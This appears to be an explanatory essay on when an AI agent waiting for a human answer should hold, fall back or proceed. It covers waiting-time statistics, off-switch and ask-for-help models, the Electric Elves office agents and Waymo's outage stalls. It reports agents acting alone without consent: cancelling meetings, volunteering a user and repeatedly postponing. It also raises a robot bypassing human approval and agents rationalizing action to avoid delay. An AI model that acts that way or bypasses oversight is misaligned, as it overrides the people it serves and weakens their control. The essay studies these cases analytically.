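# How Long an AI Agent Should Wait for a Human Answer: Holding, Falling Back or Proceeding When Reply Times Are Heavy-Tailed

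## What can an agent do while its question goes unanswered?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps for someone, often with the power to change files, send messages or spend money. At some point it will be unable to tell what its user wants, or whether an action is safe, and it can then ask a person. The reply may take minutes or days, and sometimes it never comes. Meanwhile the agent has to decide whether to wait or do something else. The best choice depends on how harmful a delay would be, how risky it is to act and how likely an answer still is.

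### The database example

In a fictitious case, an agent is moving a company's customer database from an old server to a new one. Halfway through, it finds records that do not match and asks an engineer whether to overwrite them. The company's online shop stays closed, at a cost of $100 an hour, until the question is settled. The old server still works, and the agent can go back to it for $600 and reverse that step later. Overwriting carries a 5% chance of an irreversible $40,000 loss, which averages out to $2,000. If the engineer answers, the problem ends at no further cost.

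The agent can hold, fall back or proceed. If it holds, it stays in its present state and keeps waiting for the answer. If it falls back, it moves to a prepared state that has some disadvantage but is reversible, and it stops depending on the answer. If it proceeds, it takes the action it was unsure about, without having the answer.

To weigh these options, the agent needs three quantities. The waiting cost is the loss that builds up while the agent holds. When it builds up at a constant hourly rate, that rate is written c, and here c = $100. The risk of acting is the probability that proceeding is wrong, here 5%, and the size of the resulting harm, here $40,000. The third quantity is the chance of an answer. The example does not yet include a number for it, and it takes more work to estimate than the other two.

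Some of the arithmetic works without it. If averages are the right way to judge an irreversible loss, which is open to dispute, the agent should not proceed, because proceeding costs $2,000 on average and falling back costs $600. Overwriting would be cheaper than falling back only if the chance of disaster were below 1.5%. The remaining choice is between holding and falling back, which costs as much as six closed hours. An agent that knew whether the engineer would reply within six hours should hold if so and fall back immediately if not, since waiting first only adds to the cost. Without the old server, the agent would have to compare holding with proceeding, which costs as much as twenty closed hours.

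The cost of the hours already spent waiting should not affect the agent's decision. After three hours without an answer, the $300 lost cannot be recovered, and the agent still has to choose between paying $600 and paying $100 for each further hour. To make that choice, it needs a forecast of the remaining wait.

It can also combine the options by holding for a while and then acting. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a catalogue of ways software agents and human analysts share work, sorts the delay before an action into four kinds: no delay, a fixed duration, a duration the agent calculates from a metric, and a delay until another party acknowledges the action. An agent that requires acknowledgement will hold forever if nobody replies. A fixed duration is a timeout, after which the agent stops holding if no answer has come. Calculating the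 delay case by case is more ambitious and, for an unanswered question, requires estimating the probability of a reply.

### Putting the wait into numbers

The response time, T, is the time from sending a request to receiving its answer. If no answer ever comes, T is infinite. The tools for describing T come from statisticians who study how long patients live and machines run. A request that is still open corresponds to a patient who is still alive.

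The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a request is still unanswered after time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

If 20 requests in 100 are still open after an hour, S(1) = 0.2. The response rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the answer arrives now, given none so far. It equals the speed at which answers come in at time t, divided by the share of requests still open:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

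Statisticians call it the hazard rate, a name that suits deaths better than emails. Finally, the expected further wait is the average time still to go, given the silence so far. Statisticians know it as mean residual life, and it equals the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t):

m(t) = E[T − t | T > t] = (1/S(t)) ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du

This is the forecast that the shop needs. From time t onwards, holding until the answer comes costs $100 × m(t) on average.

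The simplest case is a constant response rate. Suppose the engineer answers at a rate of 0.5 per hour, however long the question has been open. Then S(t) = e^(−0.5t), so 61% of such requests are still open after one hour, 37% after two and 5% after six. The mean response time is 1/0.5 = 2 hours. The expected further wait is also 2 hours, however long the agent has already waited, just as a run of failures to throw a six doesn't change the chance of a six on the next throw. Holding therefore costs $200 on average from any moment on, less than the $600 for falling back, so the agent never has a reason to switch. If the rate were below one answer per six hours, the agent should fall back at the outset. A time limit on holding doesn't help in either case.

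The median wait is the time by which half of all requests have their answer. At the constant rate above, it is 1 hour 23 minutes, somewhat shorter than the mean, because a few long waits pull the mean up. The gap can be much wider. If nine out of ten requests get an answer after ten minutes and the tenth after fifty hours, the median is ten minutes and the mean is over five hours. The shop pays by the hour, so its average bill depends on the mean and comes to $515. A manager who budgeted for the engineer's usual ten-minute answer would have set aside $17. If even one request in a thousand never gets an answer, the mean is infinite, but the median barely changes.

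The term heavy-tailed refers to long waits of this sort. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, describe them as extreme values that are more common than expected. More exactly, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of very long times falls more slowly than any exponential: for every λ > 0, the product e^(λt) · S(t) has no upper bound as t grows. The table compares the constant rate with a heavy-tailed curve that has the same mean. Both are only illustrations, and the response curve for the database example comes later.

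| | Constant rate: S(t) = e^(−t/2) | Heavy tail: S(t) = 1/(1 + t/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Median response time | 1 h 23 min | 50 min |
| Still unanswered after 6 hours | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Still unanswered after 24 hours | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| Response rate at the start | 0.5 per hour | 1 per hour |
| Response rate after 24 hours | 0.5 per hour | 0.08 per hour |
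| Expected further wait after 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Expected further wait after 24 hours | 2 hours | 26 hours |

The person with heavy-tailed reply times typically answers sooner than the other, but is nearly a thousand times as likely to leave a question unanswered for a whole day. Each hour without a reply from this person adds an hour to the expected remaining wait. At the start, holding until the answer comes would cost the shop $200 on average. After six hours without a reply, continuing to hold would cost another $800 on average, and by then falling back is cheaper.

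### Why formal models left the wait out

AI safety researchers have built several formal models of agents that ask people for help, but in most of them the answer arrives at once. The researchers wanted to know whether a machine has any reason to defer to a person, and whether it can learn from a person without making a fatal mistake along the way. Instant answers make those questions simpler to study, but they also mean that the agent loses nothing by holding, so there is little to decide about how long to hold.

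The model closest to the database example is a game between a robot and a human. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot three moves: act directly and bypass the human, announce the action and wait for the human's response, or switch itself off. They correspond roughly to proceeding, holding and falling back. The action is worth some amount U to the human, and the robot is unsure how much. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. Writing π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the gain from waiting over the best other move is

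Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

If the human allows an action exactly when it does no harm, Δ is never negative, so waiting is never a mistake. The formula doesn't include delay or any penalty for asking. The human also always responds, because the game has no move for staying silent.

In the database example, an instant answer costs nothing and the best alternative costs $600, so Δ is $600. If each hour of waiting costs $100, the gain from holding until the answer comes is $600 − $100 × E[T], which is negative when the mean response time E[T] exceeds six hours. The guarantee therefore fails for a perfectly rational human who is slow to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their game as a one-shot decision problem and left a sequential version to future work. Later treatments kept the single exchange. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the formula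 for Δ without a term for time, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also leaves repeated interaction to future work.

In another family of models, the agent can consult a mentor at any step of a long run of decisions. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keeps a set of world-models that together hold, say, 95% of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. At each timestep it compares that worst-case value with an estimate of what the mentor would achieve. If the mentor looks better by a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero whatever the agent does, the mentor picks the action in that same timestep. The agent therefore never waits for an answer, and its value function, which adds up discounted rewards, includes no penalty for asking. The probability of asking tends to zero over time because the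 agent learns. The zero-value case matters most here, because every available action might then end in disaster, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor always being there to take over.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made similar assumptions about time. In their model, each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. When it queries the mentor, it learns the mentor's action and receives that action's payoff within the same step. Queries carry no penalty, but their number must grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent asks less and less often.

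In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees the state, decides whether to ask, sees the mentor's answer and only then acts. The answer arrives after the action only in one intermediate model in the proof, which assumes that catastrophe cannot happen. When a single number describes the state, the bound on queries grows as the three-quarter power of the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, that is 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps and about 32,000 in a million. Plaut and colleagues treat the number of queries and the agent's shortfall against the mentor as separate objectives, and say in a footnote that it is unclear how to trade one against the other. The number of queries measures the burden on the mentor, and is the same whether a question stays open for a minute or a week.

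The assumption is reasonable in the settings Plaut and colleagues have in mind, such as a doctor overseeing AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous car, because the person is already at hand. A timestep also has no fixed length, so one could stretch it until the answer arrives. But that works only if nothing changes in the meantime, and each hour of waiting costs the shop $100.

The more recent *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) does penalize waiting. It models several agents that share one busy person, with a fixed penalty per period for each unfinished task and separate penalties for sending a question and for answering it. The person is free with a fixed probability in each period, so a lone question waits two periods on average if that probability is one half. This is the constant response rate again, in discrete form, so a long silence does not make the person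 any less likely to be free in the next period. While its question is pending, an agent can keep searching old records for the missing information, but each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed. In one numerical example, that chance falls from 30% to about 2% after five failures. The agent cannot proceed on a guess, because a task counts as complete only once the records or the person have supplied the missing information.

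Earlier researchers had considered this wait, though. According to Wang and colleagues, Scerri and co-workers published a model in 2002 in which an agent can hand a decision to a person whose response time is uncertain, and can later revise that transfer.

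## Why did endless waiting and a five-minute limit both fail?

The 2002 model came out of an office system whose agents had tried two simple waiting rules, with bad results. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the system and the model. Adjustable autonomy means that an agent varies how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to others.

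The system, Electric Elves, ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had a software proxy called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for research talks and ordered lunch. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge, since Friday had only clues such as the position of the user's handheld device. But Friday could ask the user, either through the handheld or in a window on their workstation.

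### The two rules

At first Friday learned from examples. It recorded a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. A standard learning program turned the replies into two sets of rules, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask. Early tests went well. But whenever Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for a user who never replied.

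The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. Performance improved, and they put the system into round-the-clock use, where it made four mistakes serious enough for them to list. Two came directly from the limit. When no reply arrived in time, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. The other two came more from the learned rules. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that didn't factor in the nuisance to everyone else.

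Endless waiting did not account for the harm caused by delay, nor did the five-minute limit account for the risk of acting without an answer. A better rule would have to weigh the two in each case.

### Ask, then act at time T

Scerri and colleagues compared waiting rules by their expected utility, the average value of the outcome minus the average loss incurred in reaching it. The calculation uses Q_H(t) and Q_A(t), the quality of the decision that the human and the agent, respectively, would make at time t. Quality includes both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. The calculation also uses the probability of a reply at each moment and W(t), the total loss from leaving the decision unmade until t. W(t) never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the damage is complete. The agent may also have an action that gains time but causes some loss itself, such as postponing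 the meeting.

A plan built from these moves is a transfer-of-control strategy, and the researchers write it as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A has the agent decide, and D buys time. A number in brackets is a time limit. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides alone if no reply comes. H by itself means the agent waits endlessly. The plan ends as soon as either party makes the decision.

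For "ask, then act at time T", the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

where f(t) = −S′(t) is the speed at which replies come in. The integral covers replies that arrive before T, each with the waiting cost up to that moment. The last term covers the cases in which T passes in silence, which happens with probability S(T), and the agent then decides alone.

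In the database example, the engineer's answer ends the problem at no further cost, so Q_H = 0. The agent's own decision is worth −$600 if it falls back and −$2,000 if it proceeds, and W(t) = $100 × t. Suppose again that the engineer answers at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour. Writing K for the cost of the agent's own move, the formula gives an expected cost of

200 + (K − 200) · e^(−T/2)

| Time limit T | Ask, then fall back | Ask, then proceed |
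|---|---|---|
| Zero | $600 | $2,000 |
| 5 minutes | $584 | $1,927 |
| 1 hour | $443 | $1,292 |
| 6 hours | $220 | $290 |
| No limit | $200 | $200 |

Five minutes of patience barely improves on not asking at all, because 96% of such questions are still open when the limit expires.

### When to take the decision back

The researchers proved a condition for whether the agent should ever take a decision back. It should do so if, at some moment, the expected cost of waiting any longer exceeds the gap in quality between the human's decision and its own. With a constant hourly cost, and given the silence so far, the condition is

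c · m(t) > Q_H − Q_A

For the shop, this means falling back once the expected further wait exceeds six hours. This condition determines whether a time limit is worth having. The best limit is the T that maximizes EU(T).

Scerri and colleagues conclude that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the human indefinitely if the response rate is constant and the waiting cost does not accelerate. At a constant response rate, the expected remaining wait is the same however long the agent has already waited. So if asking was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile now, even though the total waiting cost may end up high. In the table, too, every extension of the limit lowers the expected cost.

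So the rule that left people sitting in meeting rooms is the right one under these assumptions. Under the researchers' model, it failed in the office because the harm from waiting there grows faster as the wait gets longer. Keeping a full room waiting for half an hour is much worse than for five minutes. The researchers modeled this harm as growing exponentially. They say a polynomial would also have worked, but the exponential made the mathematics cleaner.

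A rising hourly cost can justify a time limit even when the response rate stays constant. Suppose the shop's hourly loss started at $100 and doubled every two hours. At 0.5 answers per hour, holding saves an average of 0.5 × $600 = $300 per hour in avoided fallback costs, so it is worthwhile until the hourly loss reaches $300, after about 3 hours 10 minutes. If there were no old server and the agent's only alternative to holding were to proceed, the saving would be 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000 per hour and the limit would be about 6 hours 40 minutes. A falling response rate can also justify a limit, even at a constant hourly cost, but the researchers did not calculate that case.

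### What was wrong with five minutes

To apply the model to Friday, the researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to respond when Friday asked at their workstation, an hour when it asked by handheld, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. The article includes no measured reply times to support these estimates.

If users responded at a constant rate, they would answer 63% of workstation questions within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld questions and 0.2% of presentation requests. The limit therefore gave users a fair chance to answer only when they were at their desks. In the other two cases, Friday asked and then nearly always decided alone, which partly explains why it volunteered Tambe.

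The stakes also varied. For some decisions Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's, and for others the researchers valued the user's judgement at ten times Friday's. They found that asking and then acting after five minutes does well in the first case and very badly in the second. The best plan depended on where the user was and how important the meeting was, so any single plan would sometimes go badly wrong.

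### Buying time

If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the group again has 15 minutes before the meeting, when an unanswered question does little harm. But postponing disrupts everyone's calendar, so it is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm of that disruption. Unlike falling back, postponing leaves the agent still dependent on the answer.

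Scerri and colleagues found that, when the harm from waiting grows exponentially and the response rate is constant, acting to gain extra time helps most if the probability of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If a reply is unlikely, it probably won't come during the extra time either, and whatever the agent gave up to get that time is wasted. If a reply is very likely, it will probably arrive soon anyway, so the extra time can prevent little harm.

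The shop example can show the same pattern with simpler arithmetic. Moving the clock back saves nothing when every hour costs the same, so suppose instead that the agent could rent a stand-in system that kept the shop open for three hours while the question stayed with the engineer. Without the stand-in, the agent would choose the cheaper of holding and falling back. The stand-in is worth the cost of that option multiplied by the chance that the engineer answers within the three hours.

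| Engineer's mean response time | Cost without the stand-in | Most the stand-in is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $50 (hold) | $50 |
| 2 hours | $200 (hold) | $155 |
| 6 hours | $600 (either) | $236 |
| 24 hours | $600 (fall back) | $71 |
| 60 hours | $600 (fall back) | $29 |

At a rent of $100, the agent should take the stand-in when the engineer's average reply time is two or six hours, but not in the other three cases. The stand-in is worth the most at six hours, where holding and falling back are equally good choices.

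The researchers proved that there is no general rule for how often an agent should buy time. For any number of postponements, some combination of the harm done by waiting, the probability of a response and the quality of the decisions makes exactly that number optimal. In practice, each further postponement annoys people more than the last, so one long postponement is better than many short ones. An agent that plans ahead can work this out, but the Friday agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times considered each five-minute delay separately.

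### The rebuilt system

The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a planning method that computes the best action for each situation by considering what might happen next. For each meeting, Friday now distinguished 2,800 situations by the time, the user's location, any reply so far and the number of postponements. It predicted quicker replies from users in the office than from users on the road. The researchers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty. Users could also forbid particular actions, and some did not let Friday move meetings to lunchtime.

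The researchers also calculated the expected utility of the simpler plans. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, endless waiting −277, and asking before deciding alone 41.9. Adding a postponement after the question raised this only to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both scored 14.6, and endless waiting scored about −2 × 10¹⁷. The size of that loss reflects the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially more than it reflects the real effect of delaying a meeting. A milder curve could still favour taking the decision back from the user, provided it accelerated enough.

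Ten people used the rebuilt system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. None of the four listed mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

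This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and no comparable group kept the old version. The researchers also acknowledge that users' subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether Friday's decisions were optimal. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

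A fixed plan did work for one of Friday's tasks. The group chose its presenters by auction, and the agent running the auction had to decide when to stop waiting for bids and for the team leader's choice. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for a person and then decided alone. In replays of three auctions, the short program would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full planner. A fixed rule is adequate when the costs and the pattern of replies vary little, which was true of the auctions from week to week but not of meetings.

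Scerri and colleagues tested whether their results held beyond one office by simulating random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best plan passed control more than once. The agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there when waiting costs grew very slowly, and to give that party a brief chance before deciding alone when they grew fast. The simulations again assumed exponential costs and constant response rates, so they don't show how well the plans would work with other reply patterns.

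### Replies without memory

The general formula for EU(T) accepts any distribution of response times, but the worked results all assume memoryless replies, which arrive at a constant rate. The researchers considered this a reasonable approximation for people who move around. Friday updated its estimate of the response rate when the user changed location, but not when the user had been silent for a long time, even though silence might mean that the user had not seen the message or did not intend to reply. A constant rate also implies that everyone answers eventually, which rules out the worst case for endless waiting, a reply that never comes.

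The model also treats each decision in isolation, but the researchers point out that a person handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. In the meeting planner, any reply that arrived counted as correct.

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) drops the assumption that people are always right. It also computes the value of each action as a continuous function of the time left before a deadline. Earlier planners divided time into steps, but coarse steps can skip the moment when the agent should act, and fine steps create so many situations that planning becomes too slow. RIAACT plans how long to let a human think, and whether to spend time resolving a disagreement if the human's decision looks wrong to the agent.

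The test case was a simulated city fire with one commander and six fire engines. The human took three seconds on average to decide. The agent took about half a second, but its decisions were worse on average. The resulting plan left the decision with the human as long as more than 3.6 seconds remained, and otherwise gave it to the agent. In another test, the agent disputed a decision that a simulated commander had already made, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. Over 50 runs for each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings on average than either always accepting or always rejecting disputed decisions. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve.

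Schurr and colleagues allowed any distribution of response times, but modeled the human's as normal, with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of one second. Under that distribution, about one decision in 740 would take more than twice the average time, compared with one in seven at a constant response rate. The response rate rises as the silence goes on, so an overdue answer is probably about to arrive. When reply times are heavy-tailed, a long silence instead suggests that the answer is still far off.

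## Is holding still harmless?

Pausing can do damage, although many people consider it neutral because a stopped agent cannot overwrite a record or run someone over. The damage depends on where the agent stopped, who else needs what it is occupying and how long it stays there, which is longer when an answer is slow to come. A fleet of driverless taxis caused this kind of damage on a large scale.

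### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The employee advises the car but doesn't drive it. Three days later, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, that requests for confirmation had spiked and formed a backlog, and that late answers had added to the congestion.

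The city held a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, and a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, or about two stoppages per car. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), listed at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

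According to Waymo's Chinmay Jain, the cars coped well at first, but more of them asked for help as the evening went on, and the remote staff fell behind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

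Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He blamed operational management, not the cars' software. Early on, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's later account of a backlog is more specific, but outsiders can't check it in detail because the company declined to tell the hearing how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic. Such figures are scarce across the industry. None of the seven companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

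### Where the harm comes from

The closed shop in the database example steadily loses $100 an hour. This kind of harm is the easiest to include in a calculation, and the agent's owner notices it because the owner pays for it.

A pause can also keep other people from using something they need. Databases commonly lock a record while a program is changing it, so that two programs can't change it at once. If the agent stops partway through a change, it may keep the lock, and a clerk who wants to correct a customer's address also has to wait for the engineer to answer. Stopped cars can block space in the same way. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

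Some tasks are safe before they start and after they finish, but not in between. The shop is closed because the agent found the mismatched records halfway through the move. If it had compared the records before starting, it could have asked the same question and waited harmlessly with the shop open. During the power cut, some cars stopped before the junction and others stopped in the middle of it, where traffic had to swerve around them. An agent should therefore check for anything it might need to ask about before it leaves a stable state. If a question comes up later, it may do better to finish or undo the current step before waiting.

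Waiting can also remove the options it was meant to preserve. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes how some cars in the July gridlock ran out of battery and needed tow trucks. A stopped car can still pull over when an answer arrives, but only if it has some charge left.

Finally, a stopped agent can get in the way. Stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks that had come for the cars with flat batteries, which prolonged the wait. Most of this harm falls on people who have no say, and an agent that counts only its owner's losses will hold for too long. If the closed shop also leaves a supplier's drivers idle at $150 an hour, the total waiting cost rises to $250 an hour. Falling back then becomes worthwhile once the expected further wait exceeds 2 hours 24 minutes, instead of six hours.

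### How the cost grows

The total waiting cost W(t) can grow steadily, grow at an accelerating rate, stop at a cap, or arrive all at once. The table compares these four patterns for the shop. The last column assumes that the engineer answers at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour and that falling back is instant and costs $600.

| Waiting cost | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | When to fall back |
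|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $100 an hour | $100 | $600 | $1,200 | $2,400 | Never |
| Accelerating: $100 an hour at first, doubling every two hours | $120 | $2,020 | $18,200 | $1.2 million | After 3 h 10 min |
| Capped: $100 an hour for eight hours, then no further loss | $100 | $600 | $800 | $800 | Never |
| Step: no loss for eight hours, then $3,000 at once | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Just before 8 hours |

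Traffic jams are a good example of accelerating losses, because each blocked junction backs up into the next. But no shop of this size could lose $1.2 million in a day, so an accelerating curve has to flatten eventually.

The capped version would suit a one-day sale that ends after eight hours. Once two hours have passed, the shop can lose at most another $600, so falling back can no longer save money, even if the engineer never replies. The longer the agent waits, the less it can gain by giving up on an answer, although a long silence is normally a reason to give up.

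A contract that imposes a penalty if the shop isn't open by evening would produce a step in the cost of waiting. The agent can wait nearly eight hours at no cost, by which time 98% of such questions have an answer, and fall back in the remaining 2% of cases, which costs $11 on average. If switching to the old server takes two hours, the agent has to start the switch after six hours of waiting, and the average rises to $30. An agent that treated the penalty as spread evenly over the eight hours, at $375 an hour, would expect holding to cost $750, so it would fall back immediately and pay $600.

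Sometimes nobody knows when the harm from waiting will jump. A car stopped on an empty street does little harm until an ambulance needs to pass. If each hour of waiting carries a 1% chance of an event that would cost $10,000, the agent should count that risk as $100 an hour from the start, even though most such waits end without any loss.

### When every agent asks at once

All these calculations rely on an estimate of how soon the answer will come. An agent that bases this estimate on ordinary days will be badly wrong when many agents run into the same problem at the same time.

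Suppose one engineer looks after thirty shops, each with its own agent moving a database. The engineer normally answers a question in two hours on average, so each agent holds and expects the wait to cost its shop $200. Then a network fault corrupts records at every shop, and all thirty agents ask questions within a minute. The engineer starts immediately and takes 20 minutes per question, so the average wait is 5 hours 10 minutes and the last agent waits ten hours. The shops lose $15,500 in total, compared with $6,000 if the agents' separate estimates are added up. After six hours, twelve questions are still open, when only one or two would be expected from past reply times.

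If each agent knew its place in the queue, the last twelve would fall back immediately and the total would drop to $12,900. The shops would lose only $1,000 between them if the engineer took 20 minutes to work out what the fault did and then sent all thirty agents the same instruction.

Surges also produce more of the questions than their rarity suggests. Suppose an engineer receives three questions a day on 99 ordinary days and 300 on one bad day. A manager would see prompt replies on 99 days out of 100, but about half of all the questions would arrive on the bad day and wait in a long queue. A useful record of reply times would therefore include how many other requests were open at the time.

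The event that causes the questions can also slow the replies in other ways. Power cuts disrupt mobile networks, and blocked streets delay the crews who retrieve cars. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that handling the queue poorly could have made delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so advising a car at the back would achieve nothing until the one in front moved.

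Waymo's main remedy resembles the engineer's shared instruction. Jain told the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to ask. Waymo also introduced a form of triage for operational problems. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would cost money even when nothing went wrong, but unlike an instruction about dark signals, they could help with problems that nobody had foreseen.

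The cars' later troubles were of this kind. The July gridlock involved crowds and heavy traffic, not dark signals. In August, state regulators allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026), so a future surge could involve many more cars. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo's cars again blocked junctions (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

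California now requires autonomous vehicle companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks. The 30-second limit does not cover how long a car may wait for the company's advice.

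### Doing nothing as a baseline

Some AI safety research on side effects uses inaction as a baseline. An agent told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have proposed penalizing it for the difference between the results of its action and what would have happened if it had done nothing.

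One such measure, relative reachability, is the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It asks how easily the agent could still bring about each possible state of the world, s, and penalizes any loss compared with the baseline:

penalty = average over s of max{R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0}

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, with a discount for the time it takes. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it incurs a penalty. Attainable utility preservation, a related method, penalizes any change, up or down, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

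The result depends on when the inaction starts. One option is to compare the present with a world in which the agent never acted. In that world the shop is still open, so the closure counts as something the agent did. But with this baseline, an agent could earn a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

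The stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But for an agent already halfway through a task, it makes holding look harmless. The shop is closed whether the agent holds or "does nothing", so the penalty is still zero after a week. Falling back changes the situation and may incur a penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, that can happen even if the change is an improvement.

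The paper on the stepwise measure describes a related problem. If doing nothing would cause damage, the agent incurs no penalty for causing the same damage. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a car judged against that baseline could crash without penalty. The paper suggests following the road as a better baseline, but notes that such a default is hard to define without referring to the specific task.

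In these methods, the penalty is only one part of what the agent tries to optimize, and a designer can include the harm from delay in the main objective. A penalty of zero therefore doesn't mean that inaction is good or that a pause does no harm.

### What pausing has in its favour

Proceeding can be much worse than holding. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In November its cars stopped at the water and got in the way. Stopping is usually the easier mistake to fix. The shop, too, would recover more easily from a day of lost sales than from losing its records.

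Pausing keeps options open, which economists regard as valuable in itself. It also leaves the decision with people, which is one reason some developers tell their agents to stop when in doubt. An observer can easily see whether an agent stopped, but can't easily tell whether it estimated the harm from waiting correctly. An agent allowed to act whenever delay seems harmful could rationalize acting too often.

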